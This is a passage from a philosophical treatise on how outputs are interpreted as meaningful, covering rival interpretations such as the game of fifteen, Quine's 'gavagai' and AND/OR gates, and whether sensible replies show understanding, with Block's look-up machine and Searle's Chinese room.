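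Dennett can reply to Stich that when a system falls short of rationality, the intentional stance stops giving precise answers and we have to look at how the system works. Repair theory looks at how pupils work, but still uses meanings to explain their mistakes. In this theory, a pupil gets stuck because four is less than seven, and swaps the digits in order to carry on. An account of a mistake can therefore mention what someone is trying to do and what the symbols mean without assuming they are ideally rational.

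Some philosophers deny that belief requires even a minimum of rationality, and Fodor and Lepore give a reason to take this seriously. Dennett argues that natural selection would favour creatures with mostly true beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply that if selection is why our beliefs are mostly true, that is a fact about our history, not a condition every believer must meet. Defining beliefs as mostly true doesn't help either. A creature might have *shmeliefs*, which work exactly like beliefs and are about things in the same way, but which aren't required by definition to be mostly true. To rule out mostly false shmeliefs, Dennett would need to show that states can't be about anything unless they are mostly true.

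Haugeland's argument about arithmetic salad supports only part of that claim. If a creature's outputs are false at random, nothing in its behaviour favours one set of meanings over another. But the child who writes 253 could get every answer on a page wrong and still give us good evidence of what the numerals mean. An interpreter needs some pattern that depends on the meanings, and reasoning well is only one such pattern. A creature whose behaviour shows no such pattern might conceivably still have beliefs, but its inputs and outputs alone would give nobody grounds for saying what they were.

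### Why no percentage will do

No fixed error rate, such as 20% of outputs, can determine when an interpretation fails, because the error rate depends on which inputs are tested. The child in our example always follows the same rule, which gives the right answer when no column requires borrowing and a wrong answer when any column does. A teacher could therefore get a score of 100% or 0% by choosing the problems. If the problems are random three-digit ones with a larger hundreds digit on top, the top digit in each of the other two columns is at least as large as the bottom one 55% of the time, so the child gets 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, right.

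A percentage can also mislead when the rate expected by chance is left out. Picking columns at random gives a legal move more than 99% of the time on the very tall Connect-4 board, while picking pairs of squares at random gives a legal chess move only 0.8% of the time. A score of 60% would therefore be strong evidence in chess but far below chance in Connect-4.

A better measure is how much an interpretation improves our predictions. Before each new output, the interpreter uses her reading to assign a probability to every output that might come next. We compare this with a guess that ignores what the tokens mean. If *P*_I is the probability that she gave to the output that actually came, and *P*₀ the probability it had under the guess, her gain in bits is

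log₂(*P*_I / *P*₀).

Suppose the child does ten new problems that require borrowing, and the answers range from 0 to 999. An interpreter who expects the smaller-from-larger rule gives 90% to the answer it predicts and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the others. A uniform guess gives each answer 0.1%. Relative to that guess, the interpreter gains about 9.8 bits when the child follows the rule and loses about 3.3 when the child does something else. If the child follows the rule on eight problems and departs from it on two, she gains about 72 bits in total. An interpreter who was equally confident that the child would subtract correctly would lose about 33 bits if none of the answers was right. If the child answered at random, both interpreters would be likely to lose about that much.

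The same calculation applies to both games. Suppose a chess player makes legal moves only 60% of the time, and an interpreter expects this but can't tell which legal move will come next. If 32 of the 4,032 pairs of squares are legal moves, she gains about 3.2 bits per move on average compared with guessing squares at random. In tall Connect-4, all seven columns are nearly always open, so she gains nothing by expecting legal moves, however many the program makes.

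This measure still depends on choosing the guess fairly. If a simple physical description predicts the outputs just as well, we should compare the interpretation with that description. The measure also has to count against an interpreter who needs a new rule for every few outputs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a *unity condition* that helps with both problems. It lets us use concepts such as belief and desire only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common.

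A thermostat fails this condition because one physical mechanism already explains every time it turns on the heating. Someone who wants a warmer house might close a window, light a fire or call a plumber. These actions have almost nothing physical in common, but the desire explains them all. The smaller-from-larger rule likewise explains 253, 321 and 345, which are unrelated as marks on paper. A separate excuse for each answer would not meet the condition, even if the excuses covered every mistake the child had made.

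## When two interpretations make equal sense

Two interpretations can also predict a system's outputs equally well. Tables T and S both made Haugeland's first six equations true, though one more token could separate them. Two different interpretations of one system are *rival interpretations* if both meet a cogency condition. Some rival interpretations agree on every output the system could produce.

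### The game of fifteen

Suppose we write these numbers on a noughts and crosses board.

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and each set is one of the board's eight lines. In another game, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9 that nobody has taken. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

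Imagine a device with nine keys, marked A to I, and a light next to each. A person presses a key, and the device responds by turning on a light. We can read the letters as the squares of a tic-tac-toe board, row by row, or as the numbers 2, 7, 6, 9, 5, 1, 4, 3 and 8 in a game where a player wins by holding three numbers that add up to 15. Suppose the person has pressed A and B, and the device has lit E and now lights C. On the first reading, the device blocked the person from completing the top row. On the second, the person held 2 and 7 and needed 6, so the device took it.

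Let *I*_b be the reading as squares and *I*_n the reading as numbers, with *R*_b and *R*_n as the standards for the two games. For every context *c* and output *o*,

(*I*_b(*c*), *I*_b(*o*)) ∈ *R*_b exactly when (*I*_n(*c*), *I*_n(*o*)) ∈ *R*_n.

Each free square corresponds to a free number, and each winning line to a winning sum. So the device meets both cogency conditions or neither, and watching it play for longer will not help us choose between the two interpretations.

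Cogency still rules out all but eight of the 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the nine numbers to the nine letters. If the device always completes its own winning trios and blocks its opponent's, we can tell from its play which eight trios of letters win. Only the square above and its rotations and reflections, eight assignments in all, make every one of those trios add up to 15. Cogency gives no basis for choosing among these eight. Turning the square upside down, for example, replaces each number *n* with 10 − *n*, so three numbers that add up to 15 become three that add up to 30 − 15, which is also 15.

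Having the device print comments as well may not settle the matter. Suppose one comment, on the first reading, means "Corners are better than edges." On the rival reading, "corner" can mean an even number and "edge" an odd number other than 5. The comment is still true, because each even number belongs to three winning trios and each of those odd numbers to only two.

"The top middle square is next to the top right one" is harder to interpret under the rival reading, which requires a relation that holds between 7 and 6 and between 2 and 9, but not between 2 and 6. No simple arithmetical relation fits. An interpreter could invent a word that applies to the numbers in each of the twelve pairs of neighbouring squares, but only by copying the list of pairs from the board. Comments about which number is larger would be hard to interpret as being about squares for the same reason. A wider range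 of outputs can therefore make one reading much simpler than the other, even if every output is still correct under both.

### Pegs, dominoes and a war

Haugeland's peg and domino games are related in the same way on a larger scale. If a machine prints "D2, D3, D4", the output could stand for a jump on the board or a switch between the baskets. Haugeland calls two automatic systems *dynamically equivalent* if their positions and moves correspond and they also make corresponding choices. A peg-playing machine and a domino-playing machine could be dynamically equivalent, and the record of their moves would not show which was which.

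One response is that we don't have to choose between the interpretations, because the machine plays a single game and pegs and dominoes are two sets of equipment for it, like wooden and ivory chess pieces. This is convincing for games, because nothing outside a game is relevant to it. We could likewise call noughts and crosses and the game of fifteen a single game.

The response works less well for an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a program that we could read as playing chess or as simulating a war. The same output could mean "The knight takes the bishop" on the first reading and "The tanks destroy the battery" on the second. The second reading requires an odd war, in which the two sides take turns and their units move like chess pieces. But a programmer could write such a simulation, and the war it simulates would not be chess played with different equipment.

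If the program runs on an isolated computer, its outputs give us no reason to prefer either reading. Connecting it to the world can give us a reason. If we connect it to a camera above a chessboard, for example, Haugeland's condition on reports applies, and a token that appears whenever someone moves a pawn is a good report about the pawn but a bad one about infantry.

### One gate, two functions

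Rival interpretations can also arise for one of the simplest parts of a computer, an electrical gate. One such gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a high or low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. In the table, T stands for true and F for false.

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
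| low, high | low | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| high, low | low | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| high, high | high | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading, where the output is true only when both inputs are true, and "or" on the second, where the output is true when at least one input is true. Engineers would normally call it an AND-gate, but *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) points out that we can just as well use it to compute "or". Dewhurst (2022) explains that critics use these two readings to argue against the view that a device's structure alone determines which logical function it computes.

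### Quine's rabbit

Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that whole languages have rival interpretations. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate it as "rabbit", or as "undetached rabbit part", meaning a piece of a rabbit still attached to the rest. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker's reports are correct on both translations.

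She could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", since an ear and a foot are different parts. But first she has to translate the speaker's word for "same". If she takes it to mean "belongs with", the speaker has correctly said that one part belongs with the other. We made a similar adjustment when we read "corner" as "even number". Quine concluded that two conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*.

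The game of fifteen proves that a perfect rival interpretation can exist for a small system, but not that one exists for a language. A translator who changes the meaning of "same" has to make the new meaning fit remarks about the same Tuesday, the same price and the same mistake. Each adjustment may force others, and the result could become as contrived as our invented word for neighbouring squares. Quine could answer that being contrived doesn't make a translation manual false. Anyone who thinks that one manual is the correct one has to say what makes it correct, and philosophers have given very different answers.

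### Letting both readings stand

Cummins accepts rival interpretations. In his Tower Bridge picture, the physical process of the device with nine lights is a single lower span that supports two upper spans, the two games. *Interpretational Semantics* therefore treats representation as relative to an interpretation and to the function that the interpretation connects the system with. Cummins compares this with mathematical modelling, where one equation may describe two different systems, one more accurately than the other. Asking which system the equation *really* represents would be a misunderstanding.

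He argues that rival interpretations don't stop us from explaining what a system does. An adding machine no doubt simulates functions other than addition, but we can still explain why it gives correct sums by showing how its physical process corresponds to adding.

Representation can become too easy to attribute. Cummins considers someone who reads an adding machine as a multiplier. After 2 and 2, the display shows "4", which is also the product. After 1 and 3 it shows "4" again, but now the interpreter has to read it as three. The interpreter can get the right products only by ignoring the display and multiplying. Cummins therefore requires an interpretation to be *direct*, which means roughly that the computation happens in the system and not in the interpretation. He admits that he can't define this precisely, since someone could read the products off a huge table without multiplying anything.

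Another of Cummins's examples passes even this test. We could take the display "5" to mean Richard Nixon, so that 2 plus 3 equals Nixon and Nixon plus 1 equals 6. This reading is fixed and easy to apply. Cummins objects that it doesn't track anything that happens to Nixon, except what this made-up arithmetic does to him. He again admits he has no general account of which functions are too contrived to count.

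Neither problem affects the game of fifteen. The table that matches squares to numbers has nine entries and doesn't compute any moves, and people could play either game. Cummins would say only that the device represents squares under one interpretation and numbers under the other. This seems right for the device, but it is harder to accept that a woman's belief that it is raining is about rain only under an interpretation. Cummins limits his account to the kind of representation that computational theories of the mind require, and he doubts that this is the same as the content of a thought.

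### What the theorist wants to explain

Egan chooses between rival interpretations according to what the explanation is for. One of her examples comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who described a filter that takes in light intensities across the retina and computes how sharply they change. The mathematical description would be the same if the filter were part of an ear. Because researchers want to know how animals see where objects are, they say that later stages of the process represent edges. Egan calls this description an *intentional gloss*. It connects the mathematics with the ability that needs explaining, but it isn't part of the computational theory.

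She imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, which also helps its owner see its surroundings. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the textbook's author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. The new edition sells badly on Earth because readers need an appendix explaining how they see edges. Both "edge" and "edgedow" fit the mechanism on Earth, and the textbook author's choice between them depends on what readers want to know.

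Whether a response counts as an error also depends on which interpretation we choose. In poor light, the mechanism may respond to a shadow as it normally does to an edge. It still computes the same function as always, and we call the result a mistake only because we expected the mechanism to help its owner see objects.

The gate is a problem for Egan because she holds that the *mathematical* content belongs to the theory. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir objects that one physical gate can compute "or" in one setting and "and" in another. He argues that if the theory doesn't distinguish between the two, the mathematical content is also only a gloss. Egan's response, *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, describes one of his settings, in which an arm moves if at least one of two sensors is stimulated.

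Suppose our gate is in such a machine, where a stimulated sensor sends a low voltage and the arm moves when it receives one. The arm will move if either sensor is active. If we rewire the machine so that high voltages play both roles, the arm will move only if both sensors are active. The gate is the same in each case, so the difference must come from what surrounds it. Shagrir thinks the content of the voltages determines which function the gate computes. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, agree that we sometimes have to look outside the system, but they appeal to its function there rather than to content.

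In both cases, a fact about the arrangement decides between the interpretations, and that fact would hold even if nobody wanted to explain the arm. This supports Shagrir. Egan's approach works better for the device with nine lights, where a toy maker and an arithmetic teacher could each have a good reason for a different reading. But it can't explain how their own purposes came to be about anything. Egan accepts that this still needs explaining, and says that a computational model that simply assumed such meaning would make no progress.

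### Causes and histories

Dretske, Fodor and the philosopher Ruth Millikan all want the content of a thought to depend on facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Dretske starts with natural signs, such as a doorbell's ring, which indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring no longer indicates this, so natural signs of this kind are never wrong. To allow for error, Dretske adds that an animal's internal state can acquire the *function* of indicating something, which he thinks happens through learning. The state is in error when it occurs without the thing it is supposed to indicate.

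Suppose a cow in the mist makes someone think "horse". Fodor holds that the thought still means *horse*, not *horse or cow*, since cows can cause it only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows never did. For Millikan, a state's content depends on its history, specifically on what natural selection or a similar process selected it to do.

These theories handle Fodor's program well once it is connected to a chessboard or a battlefield. They have much more trouble with numbers, which don't cause anything. A causal theory gives no reason to read the nine lights as numbers, even if an engineer built the device to play the game of fifteen. Egan raises the same difficulty for Marr's filter, and thinks neither causal nor evolutionary accounts can explain its mathematical content.

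Interpretations can also tie when the things they refer to always occur together. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, which are usually flies. Egan lists some candidates for what the frog's visual state is about: a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or an undetached fly part. The frog's ancestors caught all of these at once, so their history doesn't single one out.

Suppose a robot picks up rubbish by simulating its surroundings, and we can also read its states as numbers with the same structure. Cummins argues that evolution or any other causal process responds only to the robot's physical structure, which is the same on both readings. This seems to overlook how the robot came to be designed that way. If people keep the robots that collect the most rubbish, then rubbish, unlike numbers, played a part in the history of the design. A biological theory can exclude readings about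 things that played no part in that history, but it cannot choose among several readings about things that did.

### When the output channel breaks

If causes or histories give a system's states their meaning, its outputs may not need to make sense at all. Suppose a chess computer tracks the board through a camera and announces its moves through a loudspeaker. A fault then replaces every word with a random one, so its opponent might hear "lantern" instead of a move. If the fault swapped words in a fixed way, a table could undo the swaps, as it did for the calculator with crossed wires. No table can undo random replacements, so no reading of the sounds meets a cogency condition, yet the computer may still be representing the game.

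We can get evidence of this after a repair. Suppose the computer's king left its original square and later returned during the fault, and an engineer then replaced the loudspeaker. The computer now never castles with that king, although the board looks exactly like one on which castling is allowed. When we reset the computer and show it the same board as a fresh position, it castles at once. So it must have kept a record of the king's move while everything it said was nonsense.

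So a system can represent something even if the sounds it produces aren't cogent. A defender of cogency can reply that we have put the system's boundary in the wrong place, because the loudspeaker only converts the computer's tokens into sound, and those tokens made sense throughout. Haugeland's account of boxes inside boxes already allows us to test the outputs of a part. In practice, this requires some way of reading inner states, such as the probe that recovered the board from Othello-GPT.

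Now suppose the damage is deeper. The camera still produces the usual inner token whenever there is a white pawn on e4, but the rest of the program treats this token as a bishop on one turn, as an empty square on the next, and then ignores it. The causal link with the pawn is intact, so a purely causal theory implies that the token still represents a pawn. Egan disagrees, because she holds that a causal link justifies giving a structure a content only if the system also uses the structure in a suitable way.

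Cummins takes the same side with an example from programming. Someone writes a program to play bridge and intends one of its data structures to represent the opponent's hand. If the program is a complete failure, Cummins says, the structure doesn't represent the hand, however it is labeled. But the fault may lie elsewhere in the program, which has the odd result that a list of cards can start to represent a hand because an engineer repaired some other part. A causal theorist will say that if the list matched the hand all along, it already represented the hand before the repair.

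The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The token for the pawn still carries information about the pawn, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age, so someone who found the token could learn where the pawn was. But the program no longer does anything with the token that would be right if there were a pawn on e4 and wrong if there weren't. We can call this representation, but it gives us no reason to say the computer takes there to be a pawn on e4.

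Even some philosophers who ground meaning in conscious experience accept that beliefs need more than a causal link. Egan discusses a proposal by Terence Horgan and George Graham, who think that conscious states have their contents because of what it is like to have them. All other inner states then get whatever contents make the whole set rationally coherent. This is a cogency condition on inner states that holds the contents of experience fixed. Egan doubts that experience could fix enough contents to leave only one assignment. She also observes that researchers don't work this way. Charles Gallistel, for example, studied when a desert ant's foraging succeeded and failed, and concluded that the ant represents its own position.

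A simple alarm is a harder test for the defender of cogency, because most of its signals may be false. Many animals, including fish, respond strongly to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only thing with this pattern was another animal seen from the front. Suppose predators cause only 5% of a fish's alarms. On a biological theory, the signal could still mean "A predator is facing me", because it was useful for warning of predators, but then 95% of the signals would be false.

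The signals can still meet a cogency condition, because an output can be reasonable without being probably true. Fleeing from a harmless fish does little harm, while staying near a predator may be fatal, so it makes sense to signal a predator even when the risk is only 5%. But the signal also makes sense if it means only "There is something symmetrical here", which is nearly always true. Both readings are cogent, and the fish's ancestors benefited from a signal that fits both.

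### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett argues that in cases like this there may be nothing left to discover about which interpretation is right. His example is a soft-drink machine that goes into state Q when it receives an American quarter. Suppose someone ships it to Panama. Standard machines can't distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. In Panama, a quarter-balboa also puts the machine into state Q, but it is now the correct coin and an American quarter is a slug. The meaning of the state has changed, although nothing inside the machine has.

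Dennett says that what the state meant when the machine accepted its first quarter-balboa depends on how the machine got to Panama. If a drinks company there chose the machine because it would accept quarter-balboas, the state correctly indicated a quarter-balboa. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response had no settled meaning, though it could acquire one as soon as someone saw a use for it.

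Fodor, Dretske and Searle could accept all of this about a vending machine, whose states borrow their meaning from people, but they deny that it applies to the people themselves. Suppose a man looks at an animal that resembles a horse so closely that only a biologist could tell them apart. The three philosophers hold that the man has original intentionality, so there is a fact about whether he thinks the animal is a horse, even if nobody can find it out.

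Dennett replies by imagining someone who wants to survive until 2401 and has herself frozen inside a robot. For four centuries, the robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. His opponents would have to say that all the robot's states derive their meaning from her purposes, however clever it becomes. But Dennett argues that natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes. If the robot's meanings are derived, so are ours, and there is no record of evolution's intentions that could settle the doubtful cases.

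This argument is strong against anyone who thinks selection gives thoughts their content, because selection often favours several readings equally. It has less force against Fodor, who distrusts appeals to evolution, or against someone who thinks experience fixes what we mean. It also supports only limited indeterminacy. The machine's state could mean a quarter or a quarter-balboa, but nothing in its history or behaviour would let it mean a rabbit.

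People give an interpreter much more evidence than a vending machine does. Suppose a woman who has never heard of the game of fifteen is playing noughts and crosses and says she is trying to get three in a row. We could reinterpret "row" along with everything else, but a rival reading would also have to account for the grid she has drawn, the corner she points to, and her surprise when someone shows her that the squares can hold numbers that add up to 15. If a rival reading accounted for all this as well as the ordinary one does, Dennett would say that no deeper fact could decide between them.

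## Whether outputs that make sense show understanding

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that replying sensibly to everything would not be enough to make a machine intelligent, because how it works also matters. The opposite view may seem to follow if only behaviour could decide between two readings of what a person means, since behaviour might then also be all that could decide whether the person understands anything. Block writes about intelligence rather than understanding, and by intelligence he means having thought or reason, not how clever someone is.

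### The claim that sense is enough

Defining intelligence as passing Turing's test has two problems. First, an intelligent machine might fail because a judge who was an expert on such machines recognised it by its ability to solve problems that people get wrong. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* explains that Turing therefore gave up the claim that an intelligent machine must pass, and kept only the claim that passing is enough. Second, judges can be too generous. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private, and it would be odd if a program's ability to think depended on how gullible its users were.

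Block therefore removes the judge. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined what makes a reply sensible, although he doubts that anyone could do so without begging the question. He also requires a *capacity* to reply sensibly, not a tendency, because a paralysed woman or a man who plays dumb may never say anything sensible but still has the capacity. The resulting claim is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

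The words "whatever they may be" cover inputs the system never received, as the stricter cogency condition does. The relevant part of the claim is that a system is intelligent if it meets that condition in every context that could arise in a conversation.

This claim is harder to refute than most attempts to define the mind by behaviour. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can also imagine actors who feel no pain but fake it perfectly. It is much harder to imagine someone without intelligence faking it perfectly, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence.

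### Every sensible conversation on tape

Block's counterexample is a machine that does exactly this. Its programmers and the machine proceed as follows.

1. The programmers list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many things that anyone can type in that time.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a reasonable contribution. They use their own judgment, and can be generous. If the first sentence is a request to hear some nonsense, nonsense is a sensible reply.
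3. They record these strings on tape.
4. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The programmers will probably need to imagine a specific person with a specific history, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. Suppose the interrogator asks about the sea, and the machine types that it has hated the sea ever since it was ill on a ferry. If the next question is about the ferry, the machine searches only conversations that already mention the ferry. It won't later say that it grew up on a beach in Hawaii, because the programmers would have discarded that string.

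The look-up machine therefore passes where the talking rock failed. The rock had seven sentences and nothing to offer anyone who interrupted, whereas this machine has a reply ready for every interruption. It is an intentional black box by Haugeland's definition, and a very good one. The argument against the sufficiency claim is short:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything that an interrogator types during the hour.
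2. If this capacity were enough for intelligence, the machine would be intelligent.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Block thinks that anyone who knows how the machine works will accept it, and writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, he gives the credit to the programmer who thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares the machine with a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. We stop admiring Jones's chess when we find out that he moves second against one grandmaster and first against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board.

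One objection is that people design every computer, so every computer's intelligence would belong to its designers. Block replies that designers could build a machine that, unlike the look-up machine, has general ways of learning and solving problems and works things out for itself. What it worked out would be its own achievement, just as our thoughts are our own although our parents had a lot to do with them.

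The pun and the chess game suggest that the machine is unintelligent because it echoes someone else. In a footnote, however, Block says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, in which case nobody would have thought of the pun. His main objection is that the machine's processing is so elementary. He says it lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and admits he can't say much about what this richness is. He doesn't think he needs to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

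That seems fair, but it means that the third premise rests on a judgment about one extreme case, and is little help with systems whose processing is neither as simple as searching a tape nor much like ours.

### Too big to build

The machine would also have to be impossibly large. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are

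(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible strings, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

A more economical version stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each possible response to that, and so on. If the interrogator can choose among *N* sentences at each turn and has *k* turns, the programmers have to write

*N* + *N*² + … + *N*ᵏ

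replies. For ten sentences and three turns that is 1,110, which a patient person could manage in a few weeks. For 10¹⁵ sentences and fifty turns it is about 10⁷⁵⁰. The tree halves the exponent, which is a huge saving and makes no practical difference.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. The sufficiency claim is about what intelligence is, so one conceivable exception refutes it, even if that exception is physically impossible. He adds that the machine may be physically possible too. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a head, and creatures the size of electrons might agree to do the recording if we wiped out their enemies in a particle accelerator.

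More practically, he suggests that a machine need not do better than people. People misread sentences, get bored and complain about how long the test is taking. A fairly small tree combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might do about as well as a bored person for a while. Any such scheme would eventually fail as conversations got longer, because the machine is designed to use memory in place of intelligence.

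A defender of the sufficiency claim could require conversations of unlimited length. No tape would then be long enough, but people would fail too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The defender might reply that our language mechanisms could go on for ever if we had unlimited memory and never got tired or died. Block accepts this reply because it supports his own argument. Someone who distinguishes a speaker's language mechanisms from her memory and her boredom is no longer judging her by inputs and outputs alone.

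His answer to the size objection works against defining intelligence by sensible replies, but it has much less force against the more modest view that such replies are good evidence of intelligence. A banknote is good evidence that its owner can pay even though counterfeits are possible, especially if the only known way to forge one would use up more paper than exists.

### The Chinese room and the hollow shell

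The other famous counterexample is the Chinese room, which Searle published in 1980. He argues against the view he calls Strong AI, that having a mind is just having a program. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rulebook to match their shapes with others and passes those out, and they are excellent answers. Since he understands no Chinese, he concludes that a computer wouldn't understand any just by running the same program. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and boxes. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. His conclusion is much broader than Block's because he means it to apply to any program, whereas Block thinks that some systems of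 this kind would be intelligent, even with people inside them moving the symbols.

Haugeland sorts the arguments against thinking machines into two strategies. In the *hollow shell* strategy, the critic grants that a machine might act exactly as if it understood, but argues that it still wouldn't understand because it would lack some further thing. In the *poor substitute* strategy, the critic denies that machines will ever act that well. Haugeland compares the first to saying that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, however it tasted, and the second to saying that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine.

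Searle and Block both follow the hollow shell strategy. Haugeland was sceptical of it, and went through three candidates for X.

Haugeland admits that cognitive science explains almost nothing about consciousness, but points out that nobody else has explained it either. He therefore questions how anyone can be sure that understanding requires consciousness, or that a sophisticated enough machine would never have it. This is a good reply to someone who is certain that machines can't understand, but it gives no reason to be certain that they can.

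Another candidate is original intentionality, since a computer's tokens, like the words in a book, may only borrow their meaning from people. Haugeland replies that original intentionality must depend on whether a thing has a suitable structure or dispositions in relation to its surroundings. What is written in a book doesn't affect what the book does, but a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them when challenged and change them in the face of counter-evidence, so they would seem to be its own.

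Block's argument is awkward for this reply because he extends the look-up machine to robots. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Each picture has a fixed number of dots, so only finitely many sequences of pictures are possible in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list them all and store a sensible action for each. The resulting robot would defend its opinions vigorously, using only words the programmers had written beforehand. So dispositions aren't enough, and Haugeland has to rely on the other half of his phrase, the suitable structure.

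The last candidate is caring. According to this objection, a system can't really mean anything unless its beliefs and goals matter to it. Haugeland answers that we can't settle the matter by picturing computers as cold calculators, since we want to know whether that picture is right. If a robot seemed sympathetic, ambitious and easily embarrassed, and seemed hurt when told it was an unfeeling piece of metal, it would be hard to insist that it was one.

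Haugeland expected the poor substitute strategy to do better. Computers in 1981 excelled at tasks that involve relatively few, well-defined considerations, such as formal games, and he thought it was an open question whether everyday common sense was such a task. The strategy is now much weaker, at least for short conversations, because interrogators pick a language model as the human more often than they pick the actual human. This makes the hollow shell question harder to avoid.

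### Asking for sense on the inside

If sensible outputs are not enough, we could add a condition on how the system produces them. In response to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett proposed that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system avoids the explosion in possibilities that a search tends to face as a task gets longer. The look-up machine clearly fails this condition.

Block first objects that the condition is ambiguous. It could require a system to avoid the combinatorial explosion altogether, or only to put it off for long enough. If putting it off is enough, some compact variant of his machine may qualify. If not, people may fail the condition, since our own minds may only put it off. For his second objection, he describes a computer that starts with the position and speed of every particle in someone's body and calculates what the person's fingers will type. It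 avoids the explosion because it solves the same equations over and over, but Block thinks it would only mimic someone doing philosophy, without doing any.

Haugeland's information processing system suggests a different condition, that the outputs should come from parts which are themselves interpretable. But the look-up machine meets this condition too. One part takes in a sentence and a tape and picks out the matching strings, another chooses among them, and a third types the next line. Each part does something sensible with its own inputs, but what it does has nothing to do with ferries or the sea.

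The condition therefore has to be stronger and require that some of the tokens passed between the parts are about the subject of the conversation and combine to produce the reply. A person who says she won't take the ferry because it made her ill has a memory of being ill and an expectation that it would happen again, and she could use either for other purposes, such as advising a friend. The look-up machine's tape mentions the illness only within whole conversations, and no part of the machine can extract that information and use it for something else.

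| System | What its parts deal with | Does the stronger condition exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up machine | Strings of sentences | Yes |
| Jones and the two grandmasters | Moves to copy | Yes |
| Stored table of products | Pairs of numerals and their entries | Yes |
| Particle simulator | Positions and speeds | Yes, unless patterns among the particles count as parts |
| Simulator of a person's psychology | Descriptions of that person's thoughts | Unclear |
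| Chinese room whose rules keep a record of the topic | Characters that stand for things under discussion | No |

The simulator of a person's psychology is the difficult case. Block imagines a robot double whose computer contains a theory of someone's mind. When a friend asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the computer calculates that the person would say "Heraclitus" and makes the robot say it. Block finds it far from obvious that manipulating descriptions of someone's thinking is itself thinking. He argues that the states of such a device don't cause one another in the way our mental states do. But if the theory is complete, the descriptions ought to follow one another in the same order as the thoughts, and for corresponding reasons. An interpreter could then read a token as "she is thinking of Heraclitus" or as a thought of Heraclitus, and both readings would make sense of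 everything the robot did. Block's claim needs a full argument, which he says he has no room to give.

The stronger condition allows intelligent systems to work differently from people. Requiring them to work as we do would be chauvinism. Block imagines that we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps we reason directly in something like English, while they first translate everything into a language in which the logic is easier to follow. It would be absurd to conclude from this that they had never been intelligent, since they would still have parts that dealt with the subject of the conversation.

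### Standing by a standard

A system could meet even this condition without treating anything as a mistake. A frog that snaps at every small dark thing in flight has a useful ability to detect food, but it does not treat snapping at a pellet as a mistake. Haugeland returned to this problem in *Truth and Rule-Following*, a 1998 essay that *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes at length. He asks how the correctness of anyone's thoughts can depend on objects that are what they are regardless of what people take them to be.

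Agreement with other people can't fully explain objectivity, because everyone can be wrong about a fact such as the shape of the earth. Haugeland held that any account of objectivity has to allow for this. A whole community can't be wrong in the same way about its own customs. If everyone in it greets people by bowing, bowing is the right way to greet someone there.

His explanation begins with *constitutive standards*, which fix what it is to be a certain kind of thing. Part of what makes a piece a rook, for example, is that it moves in straight lines along ranks and files. A chess player needs two sets of skills to apply such standards. She uses her *mundane skills* to recognise the pieces, move them and notice that her king is in check, and her *constitutive skills* to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the standards.

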